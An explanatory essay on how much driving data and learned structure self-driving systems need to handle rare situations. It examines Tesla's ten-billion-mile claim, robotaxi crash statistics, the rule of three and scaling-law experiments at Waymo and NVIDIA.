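# How much data and structure machine learning needs to handle unforeseen driving situations

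## Rare situations on the road and how driving systems learn

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate based on what its cameras and other sensors record. Such cars cope well with routine traffic, and in several American cities they already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Very rare situations still cause trouble. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), an essay from the driving-technology company Mobileye, gives the example of a motorcyclist who has come off the bike and is lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic.

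A programmer who wants the car to brake for a fallen motorcyclist has to write a rule for recognising one. A rule for pedestrians might specify an upright shape, taller than it is wide, moving at walking pace, and a rule for motorcyclists might specify a rider on a machine that keeps up with traffic. The fallen rider matches neither. The programmer can add a rule for people lying down, but it would miss somebody kneeling beside a van to change a tyre. If the programmer loosened the rules to cover every shape on the asphalt, the car would make emergency stops for plastic bags and shadows.

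Machine learning seemed to offer a solution because engineers would not have to define a pedestrian by hand. They collect recordings of driving, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit the recordings. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Waymo, which runs a large driverless taxi service, says that the data determine what is relevant, "rather than brittle human priors". The computer scientist Rich Sutton had argued more generally in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods with more data and computing eventually beat hand-built knowledge. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that much of the field implicitly follows this approach, though they think that scaling up is necessary but not sufficient.

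A learned model's response to the fallen rider still has to come either from recordings of fallen riders in its training data or from something it learned in other scenes that also applies to this one.

### The training distribution and the long tail

A system's training distribution is the mix of situations it learned from, including how often each occurred. Koopman illustrates its limits in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Suppose a model is trained on recordings from dry days and rainy days. A road that is still damp after rain lies between the two groups, and the model might treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road lies far outside both, so the recordings give the model no basis for a response.

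What is rare in the data need not be rare in the world. Koopman's examples include heavy parkas in summer and high-visibility vests in a data set whose collectors avoided roadworks. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point to an odder one: an existing classification lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, while the automated systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Their remedy is to define the problem by the data. Write $P(x, y)$ for the probability, under the training distribution, of a sensor reading $x$ together with its correct label $y$. A new observation is a "corner case" when

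$$P(x, y) \approx 0.$$

Under this definition, a situation stops being a corner case once engineers add enough recordings of it to the training set. This is the simplest argument for collecting more data. The definition doesn't establish how many recordings are enough, or whether the model will then respond correctly.

Rare driving situations are a problem because there are so many kinds of them. The long tail is the set of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter for safety. An edge case is a situation from the long tail that a system's training did not prepare it for. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the problem as hay inside a much larger haystack, rather than the usual needle in a haystack.

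In *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare, or long-tail, scenes, which they sorted into eleven groups such as roadworks, vehicles cutting in, and debris. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers then removed most of that as ordinary driving, which left about 0.03 per cent of the original total, or roughly one mile in three thousand. The figure depends on what the filters looked for. It also covers all eleven groups together, and any particular object is far rarer, since the debris group alone includes both animals and furniture. Driving more is therefore an inefficient way to collect rare scenes because, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes, each additional hour of fleet driving consists mostly of common ones.

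### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

People use "unforeseen" for at least three different things, and more data helps differently with each.

The event may be rare but of a kind engineers already know about, such as a car suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. A large data set probably contains some examples of each. Schmidt and colleagues have a separate entry for such scenes, which a system observed in training but which can still end in a collision. More recordings help by turning five examples into fifty, but collecting them is expensive and slow.

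A situation can also be new because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any good data set contains. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The two images are nearly identical. Collecting every combination is not feasible, because twenty features of a scene with two possible values each already give more than a million combinations. It therefore matters whether the model has learned the parts in a way that lets it recombine them. Schmidt and colleagues similarly observe that a familiar object in an unusual place is effectively unknown to a model whose recognition depends on location,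 but is not a corner case for one whose recognition doesn't. Two models trained on the same data can therefore differ in whether they can handle the same scene.

"Structure" here means the regularities that let a learner work out unseen cases from seen ones. One is that a person is a person wherever they are in the image. Another, which is harder to learn from recordings, is that a sign in somebody's hand can change.

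Finally, the scene may contain something with no counterpart in the training data. Koopman has come across stop signs at naval air stations that require drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. More recordings of ordinary streets will not show a model what that sign means. They might still help indirectly, if the model has learned from them to slow for large things in general that approach from the side. Knowledge from outside driving might also help.

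From here on, a novel case means a situation absent from the training data, either because it combines familiar parts in a new way or because one of its parts is unfamiliar. How the fallen motorcyclist is classified depends on the data set. The scene is known but rare if the fleet has a few dozen recordings of fallen riders, and it is a new combination if the fleet has recorded motorcycles and people lying down, but never together.

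### How engineers build and train driving systems

In the traditional modular design, one module detects objects, another predicts how they will move, a third plans a path and a fourth carries it out. When a cyclist comes up behind a parked van, the detector identifies both, the predictor forecasts that the cyclist will swing out, and the planner slows the car. If the car fails to slow, engineers can trace the error to a particular module. The weakness is that each module passes on only what its designers thought the next one would need. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a burning vehicle ahead with the driving lanes around it clear. If a planner receives only positions and free space, nothing in its input indicates that the car should turn around.

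An end-to-end system is one learned model that turns sensor input directly into a driving plan, so no human-designed handover between modules can lose details such as flames. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to ALVINN, an early neural network that mapped images of the road to steering commands. The paper also notes that the term is now used loosely, since many systems called end-to-end still compute maps, objects or occupied space along the way and train all of these together toward the final plan. Failures in end-to-end systems are harder to trace. Waymo trains its components jointly but keeps readable intermediate outputs, and adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that rivals' reliance on single end-to-end systems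 introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026), though he was speaking about competitors and has an interest in defending Waymo's head start.

In imitation learning, one of the two main forms of training, the model learns to copy the recorded actions of human drivers. Given thousands of recordings in which drivers slow down behind a bus at a stop, it learns to slow down too. Such recordings are plentiful, and Guan and colleagues call imitation the dominant source of training. A known weakness is that good drivers seldom get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it.

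In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, guided by a score, rather than by copying. It might practise joining a freeway many thousands of times, gaining points for a smooth merge and losing them for forcing another car to brake. This would be too dangerous on a real freeway, so the practice happens in simulation. Waymo uses rewards and penalties in simulation to train its driving system.

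### How they test them

The easiest test to run is an open-loop test, in which the model plans but doesn't drive. Testers give the model a recorded scene, ask for a planned path, and compare it with the path the human driver took. Suppose a scooter falls over in front of the car, the human steers left, and the model plans a hard stop in its lane. Both may be safe, but a score based on the distance between the two paths counts the stop as an error. The test can also be too easy, giving a good score to a model that could hit the fallen rider. Xu and colleagues cite findings that on nuScenes, a widely used public set of driving recordings, simply extending the car's previous motion scores well without any use of the camera images.

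In a closed-loop test the model drives the car, usually in simulation, and its own errors change what it meets next. If it drifts half a metre toward the kerb, the next image shows the kerb half a metre closer, and the model has to recover. In a good simulator the other road users react as well. Waymo compares open-loop replay to stepping into a video, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't respond to the car. Closed-loop tests need more computing, and their results are only as good as the simulator. Still, a good open-loop score is weak evidence of safety in rare situations, so the type of test matters in every experiment on data and driving.

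Miles on public roads are also either supervised or driverless. In supervised driving, the software steers and a human must watch and take over when needed. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page states that the features of the system sold under that name require active supervision and do not make the car autonomous. In a driverless service, nobody in the car is responsible for driving. Waymo has logged more than 200 million driverless miles. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports nearly two million for Tesla by the end of September 2026.

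Developers can learn different things from supervised and driverless miles. When a supervisor brakes for the fallen rider, the log records the human's braking, and developers can only guess what the software would have done a second later. Waymo argues that driving without a human exposes situations that supervisors "unconsciously smooth over". Although the company profits from that argument, logs of supervised driving do have this limitation.

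### The arithmetic of one rare event

A fleet that drives ten million miles will encounter a once-per-million-mile event about ten times. Sorting those ten examples by day or night, dry or wet, and straight road or bend gives eight combinations. Even if all eight were equally likely, about two would probably have no examples, and the real gaps are larger because most driving happens by day on dry roads. A model that has to learn each combination separately has one or two examples of some and none of others. If the event involves a person on the ground, a model that can recognize one in any weather can learn from all ten.

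Rarer events are worse. If an event occurs at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, independently each time, the chance of never meeting it in $N$ miles is

$$e^{-\lambda N}.$$

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) put the rates for human driving in the United States at about 1.9 crashes per million miles and one fatal event per hundred million miles. At those rates, ten million miles of driving would include around nineteen crashes, and there is a 90 per cent chance that none would be fatal.

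The same formula shows why the tail as a whole is harder than any event in it. If there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each occurring once per hundred million miles, a fleet will encounter one every 10,000 miles on average. After ten million miles it will have encountered about a thousand dangerous situations, but some 9,000 kinds will never have come up, so the next situation will most likely be of a kind the fleet has not recorded. After a billion miles, nearly every kind will have appeared at least once. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes a fixed set of kinds, while new ones keep appearing on real roads, and many are surely rarer than once per hundred million miles.

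A system may also learn little from the rare events it does encounter. Liu and Feng (2024) estimate in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual techniques for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one. Training adjusts a model after each small batch of examples, and nearly every batch contains nothing dangerous. Learning gets harder as a system becomes safer, because it produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

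A target stated in miles, such as Tesla's threshold of ten billion, makes most sense if more ordinary driving data is enough to prepare a system for rare events. Scaling laws, fitted curves that describe how error falls as data, model size or computing grows, give a way to check this. Koopman doubts that any fleet will record enough rare events in the foreseeable future. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) goes further, arguing that the key to handling them is reasoning, not more data. Human learners are some evidence for this view, since Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. But those people already have years of experience with bodies, objects and other people's intentions, which is a kind of non-driving data.

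If ordinary driving data is not enough, engineers could add more examples of the relevant scenes, either found or generated, or train the system to recover from mistakes. They could also help the model represent the structure of the problem better, so that it brakes for a fallen motorcyclist even if its training data contained none.

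## Tesla's ten-billion-mile threshold

In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on X that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed to achieve safe unsupervised self ..." because reality has a very long tail of complexity. According to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk* (2026), he was replying to Paul Beisel, formerly of Apple and Rivian, who thought it naive to expect rivals to catch up with Tesla through simulation and limited driving on roads. The chipmaker Nvidia had just announced its own driving programme. Musk gave no calculation, and CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training* (2026) questioned whether such a round number had any basis.

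Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) calls the threshold a moved goalpost, since Musk had earlier indicated that 6 billion miles would be enough. The criticism is only partly fair, because convincing regulators takes different kinds of miles than training a model does. Teslarati notes that the 6 billion figure comes from an older company plan, in which Musk estimated the miles needed for worldwide regulatory approval.

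Tesla's customers passed the new threshold within about four months. In May 2026, Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD* put the total at 10.03 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, on, including more than 3.7 billion in cities. Nearly all of those miles were recent. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) lists about 6 million miles for 2021, 670 million for 2023 and 4.25 billion for 2025. By late April 2026 the fleet was adding roughly 29 million miles a day. Customers still had to watch the road after the total passed ten billion, and Electrek reported that Musk now expected unsupervised driving in their cars no earlier than the last quarter of 2026.

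### What only a very large fleet can record

The case for collecting this much driving is stronger than Musk's one-line version of it. An event that happens once per 100 million miles occurs about a hundred times in ten billion miles, and a fleet driving 29 million miles a day encounters another every three or four days. A company with 200 million miles has about two examples. If the event happens once per billion miles, Tesla's customers have encountered it about ten times, while the smaller fleet has an 82 per cent chance of never having encountered it.

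Simulation can't easily fill that gap. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years and is critical of mileage targets, notes in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) that simulators and closed test tracks only test what engineers have thought of. A customer's car can record an unusual railway crossing in a small town even if no engineer anticipated it. Customers also drive in far more places than any robotaxi service covers, so their recordings should include local oddities that a fleet confined to a few cities would miss. Even Electrek, which is sceptical of the milestone, accepts that no competitor can replicate this advantage.

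This doesn't make ten billion miles a general requirement. Waymo put cars on the road without drivers after a small fraction of that mileage, but it uses laser sensors and detailed maps and keeps to limited areas, as Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026) points out. A system that relies on cameras and is meant to work everywhere may need many more miles than Waymo did, and Musk's number might be about right for it or far too low.

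### Miles driven, recorded and used in training

Tesla's counter adds up the miles people drove with FSD on, but Musk was talking about training data. Cars may not save video of every mile, and Tesla may not train on all the video it saves. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 29 million miles a day is nearly a million hours of driving, filmed by several cameras at once, so Tesla almost certainly keeps only a small selection.

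How Tesla selects clips matters more than the total number of miles. In December 2025 Tesla's AI team wrote on X that FSD "is trained on billions of real-world miles, including power outages" (reproduced by Salkunrakentaja). Neither the team nor Musk explained in their posts how a car decides which clips to upload, how long the clips are, or what share of those miles contributed any. Without those details, the mileage on Tesla's counter can't be converted into an amount of training data.

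Waymo's researchers kept about 0.03 per cent of the miles they searched for rare scenes. If Tesla can find the same share in ten billion miles, it will have three million miles of unusual driving, more than a thousand times what Waymo extracted. Teslarati greatly exaggerates when it claims that each mile with FSD engaged adds edge cases.

Some evidence suggests that finding particular events in the driving records is hard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has been investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency as writing that Tesla described "internal data and labeling limitations" that kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with the system engaged. NHTSA thinks Tesla may therefore have under-reported such crashes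 for part of the period. Tesla may well use other tools to choose training clips, but a crash is about the easiest event to find in a driving log, and a near miss with a fallen motorcyclist is harder to find.

CleanTechnica also asks whether miles from 2024, when FSD made many more mistakes, should count the same as recent ones toward the ten billion. They probably should for learning what exists on roads, since a mattress on the freeway looks the same whichever software is steering. The older miles are less useful for learning how to recover from errors, because the current software makes different errors.

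### How often the fleet will meet something new

Nobody can count the kinds of event that a fleet has never met. It is possible, though, to estimate how often it will meet one. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, relies on the kinds that have turned up exactly once. If there are $n_1$ of those in $N$ observations, then

$$P(\text{the next observation is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}.$$

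To see why, suppose one observation is removed from the record at random. The rest will contain none of its kind only if that kind had appeared exactly once. So a share $n_1/N$ of the observations are of a kind not found among the others, and the next observation should be of a new kind about equally often.

The event rates lead to the same formula. Suppose kind $i$ occurs $\lambda_i$ times per mile and so, as before, has a chance of $e^{-\lambda_i N}$ of staying unseen for $N$ miles. The fleet now meets unseen kinds at a rate of

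$$\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i N}$$

per mile. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is $\sum_i \lambda_i N e^{-\lambda_i N}$, which is $N$ times as large.

Tesla has not published how many kinds of event appear only once in its records, so this example uses an invented count. Suppose ten billion miles of records contain 10,000 such kinds. If each mile is treated as one observation, the chance of meeting a new kind is 10,000 divided by 10 billion, or one per million miles. A fleet driving 29 million miles a day would then still meet about 29 new kinds of event every day.

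Most of the 29 would be harmless, such as a strange load on a trailer. The number depends on how finely engineers sort events, since a sofa and a mattress on the road could count as two kinds or both as furniture. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, an assumption that fails when the fleet expands into a country with different road signs.

Watching how $n_1$ changes is more informative. Suppose the invented fleet drives another ten billion miles. If the number of kinds seen once falls to 5,000, new kinds turn up at a quarter of the earlier rate. If it rises to 18,000, because new kinds keep replacing those that have now been seen twice, the rate has fallen by only a tenth. Tesla could calculate this from its own records, and the result would be better evidence for or against a mileage target than the mileage itself.

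### Koopman's heavy tail, and the reply to it

Koopman worries about the second pattern. In his 2018 example, a car has an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and engineers drive it for a billion miles, fixing what goes wrong. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the engineers see only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

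The two cars had the same failure rate at the start, so the engineers could not have used that rate alone to tell which car they had. They could have used the number of kinds seen once, which after the billion miles is almost zero for the first car and about 990 for the second.

After ten billion miles, the second car would have met only about a tenth of its 100,000 kinds of surprise, and would go about 1.1 million miles between surprises. Meeting 90 per cent of them would take some 230 billion miles, or nearly 22 years at 29 million miles a day. Koopman chose these numbers to illustrate a point, and nobody knows which version is closer to real roads. He also assumes that every repair works, which is optimistic. He has since written that retraining on an edge case sometimes fails to fix it, and he suspects end-to-end learning is part of the reason.

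In another respect the example is unfair to machine learning. It treats each kind of surprise as a separate fault, so that fixing one does nothing for the rest. Electrek points out that the best human drivers haven't met every possible scenario either, yet can deal safely with a wide range of them. A model that has learned to stop for solid objects in its lane doesn't need a separate lesson for each piece of furniture. Suppose further training lets the model handle a share $g$ of the kinds it has never met. If it meets those kinds at a rate of $u$ per mile, they will cause trouble at a rate of only

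$$u(1-g).$$

With $g = 0.99$, Koopman's second car would go about 100 million miles between surprises, having met hardly any of the 100,000 kinds beforehand.

Koopman accepts part of this. In the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he grants that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. He thinks a car must also be able to detect that it is facing a surprise. When people sense that something is off, they slow down to give themselves time to work out what it is. A car that did the same could stay safe around objects it failed to recognise. But learned models tend to be overconfident about cases they were not trained on, and Koopman thinks that problem is far from solved.

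The disagreement is mostly about $g$. More driving data might raise $g$, but the mileage counter doesn't show whether it does. Experiments at Waymo and NVIDIA on how much performance improves with more data come closer to measuring this.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began a small driverless service before FSD reached ten billion miles. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors on board, and the first rides without them followed in January 2026, when the FSD counter stood at about 7.3 billion miles. Customers using FSD in their own cars still had to watch the road after the counter passed ten billion.

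The driverless mileage then grew quickly from a low base. In July, Tesla claimed 380,000 miles up to its second-quarter results, with no notable incidents (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026). On 3 September it announced one million unsupervised miles and opened public rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals (Teslarati, *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*, 2026). By 18 October the total was 3.11 million. About 2.1 million of those miles were in Austin and only 113,000 were in rain, according to Tesla's first robotaxi safety report (TecnoAndroid, *Robotaxi Tesla*, 2026).

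On 2 December Tesla claimed more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total includes miles driven with a monitor on board or in testing before the service opened. If all the miles were driverless, the fleet averaged about 153,000 miles a day after 18 October, up from about 47,000 a day over the previous 45 days. A fleet of 1,300 cars could drive that far each day, but including monitored miles in the total would explain the jump just as well.

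### The dispute over the Austin crashes

By early 2026 Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin to NHTSA, two of them with minor injuries (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, 2026). Over an estimated 800,000 miles, that is one crash per 57,000 miles. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* (2026) compares this rate with Tesla's own figure for human drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles.

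With only 14 events, chance could explain some of the difference, but not all of it. The 95 per cent interval runs from about one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, and even the better end is twice the human rate. The choice of human rate affects the comparison more. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, puts it at one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. The robotaxis' crash rate would be almost nine times the first figure and three and a half times the second. Tesla cites NHTSA's estimate that 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage are not reported to the police.

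In Tesla's defence, its reports include contacts too slight for most people to mention. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article written with AI and then edited, gives a median speed before impact of 1 mile an hour across the 43 robotaxi reports filed by late November. In one, a pickup truck rear-ended a stationary Cybercab. City streets also have more crashes per mile than the mix of roads covered by a national average.

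However, most of the Austin miles had a monitor on board who could stop the car, so the software alone might have crashed more often. Descriptions of each crash could help outsiders resolve some of this uncertainty, but Tesla redacted them, while Waymo and other operators publish theirs, according to Electrek. The early record doesn't show that the robotaxis were safer than people, and the redactions make it hard to tell how much worse they were.

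### Fog, glare and what a camera cannot record

NHTSA's visibility inquiry bears more directly on the value of data. The agency opened it in October 2024, after a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. The inquiry covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies only on cameras, and a separate function is supposed to warn the driver when they can no longer see well enough. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the function gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla changed the function after the pedestrian's death, but the change would have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to Jalopnik.

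*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* adds that NHTSA knows of cases where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In July the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, due by 12 August. One concerned an internal document whose title 快科技 gives as "radar saves us" in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出"雷达拯救我们"文件* (2026).

Low sun and fog are too common to belong to the long tail. A fleet that drives millions of miles a day encounters them every morning, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the problem. If glare has washed out the image of the car ahead, the recording contains little or nothing about that car, and a million similar recordings wouldn't supply the missing information. Extra data could teach a model to recognise when the image is too degraded to use, which is the purpose of the warning function. The model would need another sensor to detect the car in those conditions.

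### Miles that teach and miles that prove

Tesla's ten billion FSD miles are suited to training, for which engineers want the strangest miles and can discard the rest. Showing that a car is safe requires counting every mile, including the dull ones, and the car must drive them without a supervisor, as it will in service. Tesla does publish a crash rate for FSD, which Electrek reports as one major collision per 5.3 million miles, compared with one per 660,000 for the average American driver. But that rate reflects the software and an attentive human working together, and most of the miles were outside cities, where crashes are rarer.

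How many driverless miles would be enough? The formula for never meeting a rare event gives the answer, with $\lambda$ now standing for the deaths a car causes per mile. Suppose $N$ miles pass without one. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, a zero must have had at most a 5 per cent chance at that rate:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda N = \ln 20 \approx 3, \qquad N \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

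Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, did essentially this calculation with the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The choice of year makes little difference, since a rate of 1.0 gives 300 million miles and a rate of 1.4 gives 214 million.

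Those figures assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles cars must drive before their death rate can be estimated to within 20 per cent. That estimate requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Musk's ten billion miles would have been enough for this if the cars had driven them on their own.

Tesla's safety report lists no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in the 3.11 million driverless miles to 18 October. The table applies the rule of three to these zero counts. The human figures in the first three rows are Tesla's estimates, as TecnoAndroid reports them, and the last row uses the 2013 death rate.

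| Event | Expected from human drivers | Chance of zero at the human rate | Highest rate consistent with zero (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 9.1 | 0.01% | a third of the human rate |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% | three quarters of the human rate |
| Pedestrian or cyclist struck | just over 0.5 | a little under 60% | five to six times the human rate |
| Death | 0.03 | 97% | about 90 times the human rate |

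The injury record looks like strong evidence, but it depends heavily on Tesla's estimate that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. That is about 290 injury crashes per 100 million miles, while Kalra and Paddock give a national figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million. At the national rate, people would have caused between two and three injuries over that distance, with a 9 per cent chance of causing none by luck. Tesla's higher figure may be justified, since *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026) reports that the comparison used local police data and city driving is riskier. But AutoGuide describes the robotaxis as confined to slow streets and car parks, so if the human figure includes faster roads, the comparison favours the robotaxis. The total also leaves out all miles driven with a monitor on board, including those on which the 2025 injuries happened.

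Tesla's 3.11 million miles are far too few to estimate a death rate. Even if all ten million miles claimed in December were driverless and free of deaths, the true rate could still be 28 times the rate for human drivers. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that ten million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. She was too pessimistic about injuries, for which her own formula requires only about four million injury-free miles. At the pace implied by the December claim, Tesla would reach the threshold for deaths, 275 million miles without one, in a little under five years. Waymo lists about 271 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026, which is close to that distance, but the threshold applies only if none of those miles involved a death.

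The formula also assumes that one unchanging system drove every mile. Tesla is preparing version 15 of FSD, which Teslarati describes as a new architecture with roughly ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Recordings from the old version can still help train the new one, but the old miles are evidence of the new version's safety only to the extent that the two versions behave alike. Tesla would have to show that they do after such a large redesign.

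## How driving improves with data in Waymo's and NVIDIA's experiments

Tesla has not published how much FSD's errors shrink when it trains on more driving. In 2025, researchers at Waymo and NVIDIA separately measured this in research models. Each team trained many versions of a similar design at different scales and fitted curves to the errors. Collecting more of the same data is reasonable if the curve is still falling steeply at the largest scale, but if it has almost levelled off, the engineers need to change something else.

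### How to read a scaling law

The simplest scaling law with an error floor is

$$L(D) = L_\infty + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

$D$ is the amount of training data, for example in hours of driving, and $L$ is the model's error on recordings it was not trained on. The floor $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain after unlimited data of the same kind. More data shrinks only $B/D^b$, and the exponent $b$ determines how fast that term shrinks.

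With $b = 0.4$, close to what NVIDIA measured, doubling the data removes 24 per cent of the error above the floor. Halving that error takes 5.7 times as much data, and reducing it to a tenth takes more than 300 times as much. With $b = 0.1$, halving it would take about a thousand times as much.

Part of the floor may exist because drivers are unpredictable. When a bus stops, some drivers wait behind it and others pull out, and no number of recordings will let a model predict with certainty what the next driver will do. A floor can also appear because the model is too small or because its inputs leave out something relevant, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. A fitted floor therefore applies to one model with one kind of data, and engineers can sometimes lower it.

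### Waymo's experiment

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models at Waymo to predict how traffic will move. The models take in the positions, headings, speeds and sizes of road users over the past five seconds, the layout of the road and the state of the traffic lights. Waymo's perception software works these out beforehand, and the models receive no images. They predict the next eleven seconds of motion for eight road users at once, which can include the Waymo car.

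The models produce that motion in small steps, much as a language model produces text. At each step, they assign probabilities to a fixed list of small movements for each road user, based on what all eight did in earlier steps. The training error, or cross-entropy, is high when a model assigns a low probability to the actual movement.

The data set consists of 59.8 million half-minute segments from 5.6 million miles driven by Waymo's human safety drivers. The segments add up to nearly 500,000 hours, which matches the abstract of Baniodeh and colleagues' paper, but their table gives 447,000. Tesla's customers drive 5.6 million miles with FSD in under five hours. However, Waymo's team filtered the recordings for variety and removed duplicates, and its models learned from the surrounding traffic as well as from the car's own path.

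The team also tested how useful that traffic is for training. It trained some models without the Waymo car's own path, then tested how well they predicted it. In this test, ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrated driving. All the recordings came from Waymo's own cars, so observation might be less useful in footage from elsewhere. Still, a count of miles driven leaves out much of what a recording contains.

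In the main study, Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, using seven different computing budgets. For each budget they looked for the best balance between a larger model and more training examples. With $C$ for computing, $N$ for parameters and $D$ for examples, they found

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{0.63}, \qquad D_{\text{best}} \propto C^{0.44}.$$

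A team with ten times the computing power should therefore make its model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. The 0.44 is different from the exponent $b$, which determines how error falls with data.

The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same amount of computing, so they needed far more examples relative to their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving data is uneventful, and a model has to process a lot of straight driving to learn less common behaviour.

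Error fell roughly as a power law as computing increased. But the points curved away from the power law, and adding a constant to the formula fitted them significantly better. This suggests that error may have a floor that more computing alone would not lower. The team mainly suspects the limited data set, simplified inputs and overlapping examples, though the unpredictability of traffic could also explain the floor. The examples overlapped because the team cut each half-minute segment into about nine, each starting 1.5 seconds after the last, so neighbouring examples were nearly the same. If the team is right, better data preparation and richer inputs would lower the floor.

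### Waymo's models in simulation

To test the traffic-prediction models at driving, Baniodeh and colleagues gave them a little extra training to follow a route and let them drive in simulation. The team chose interesting and varied scenes, and each run lasted 30 seconds. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, while others were controlled by learned models that could react. Ten times a second, the driving model generated 128 possible paths and the software chose one close to the rest, with some preference for making progress. The car followed that path for a tenth of a second before the process repeated.

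A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much more or much less of the route than the human driver had. Failures fell as the team used more computing for training, following a curve like the one for prediction error, which also included a constant. The team plots the decline but gives no percentage. It also cautions that the range of computing was too narrow to establish a power law for driving.

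The result is hard to interpret as a safety gain because the team counted hesitating too long and hitting someone as one failure each, so the total could fall without any drop in collisions. Model size and data also grew together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from data. All the driving was simulated, but Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents the result as the first sign that more data and computing can improve performance in the real world, which is plausible.

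### NVIDIA's experiment

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data more directly. Their main model is a small end-to-end system trained by imitation. It takes the current image from a front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction such as an upcoming turn, and outputs a path for the next three seconds. They left out the car's past path so that the model would have to rely on the image.

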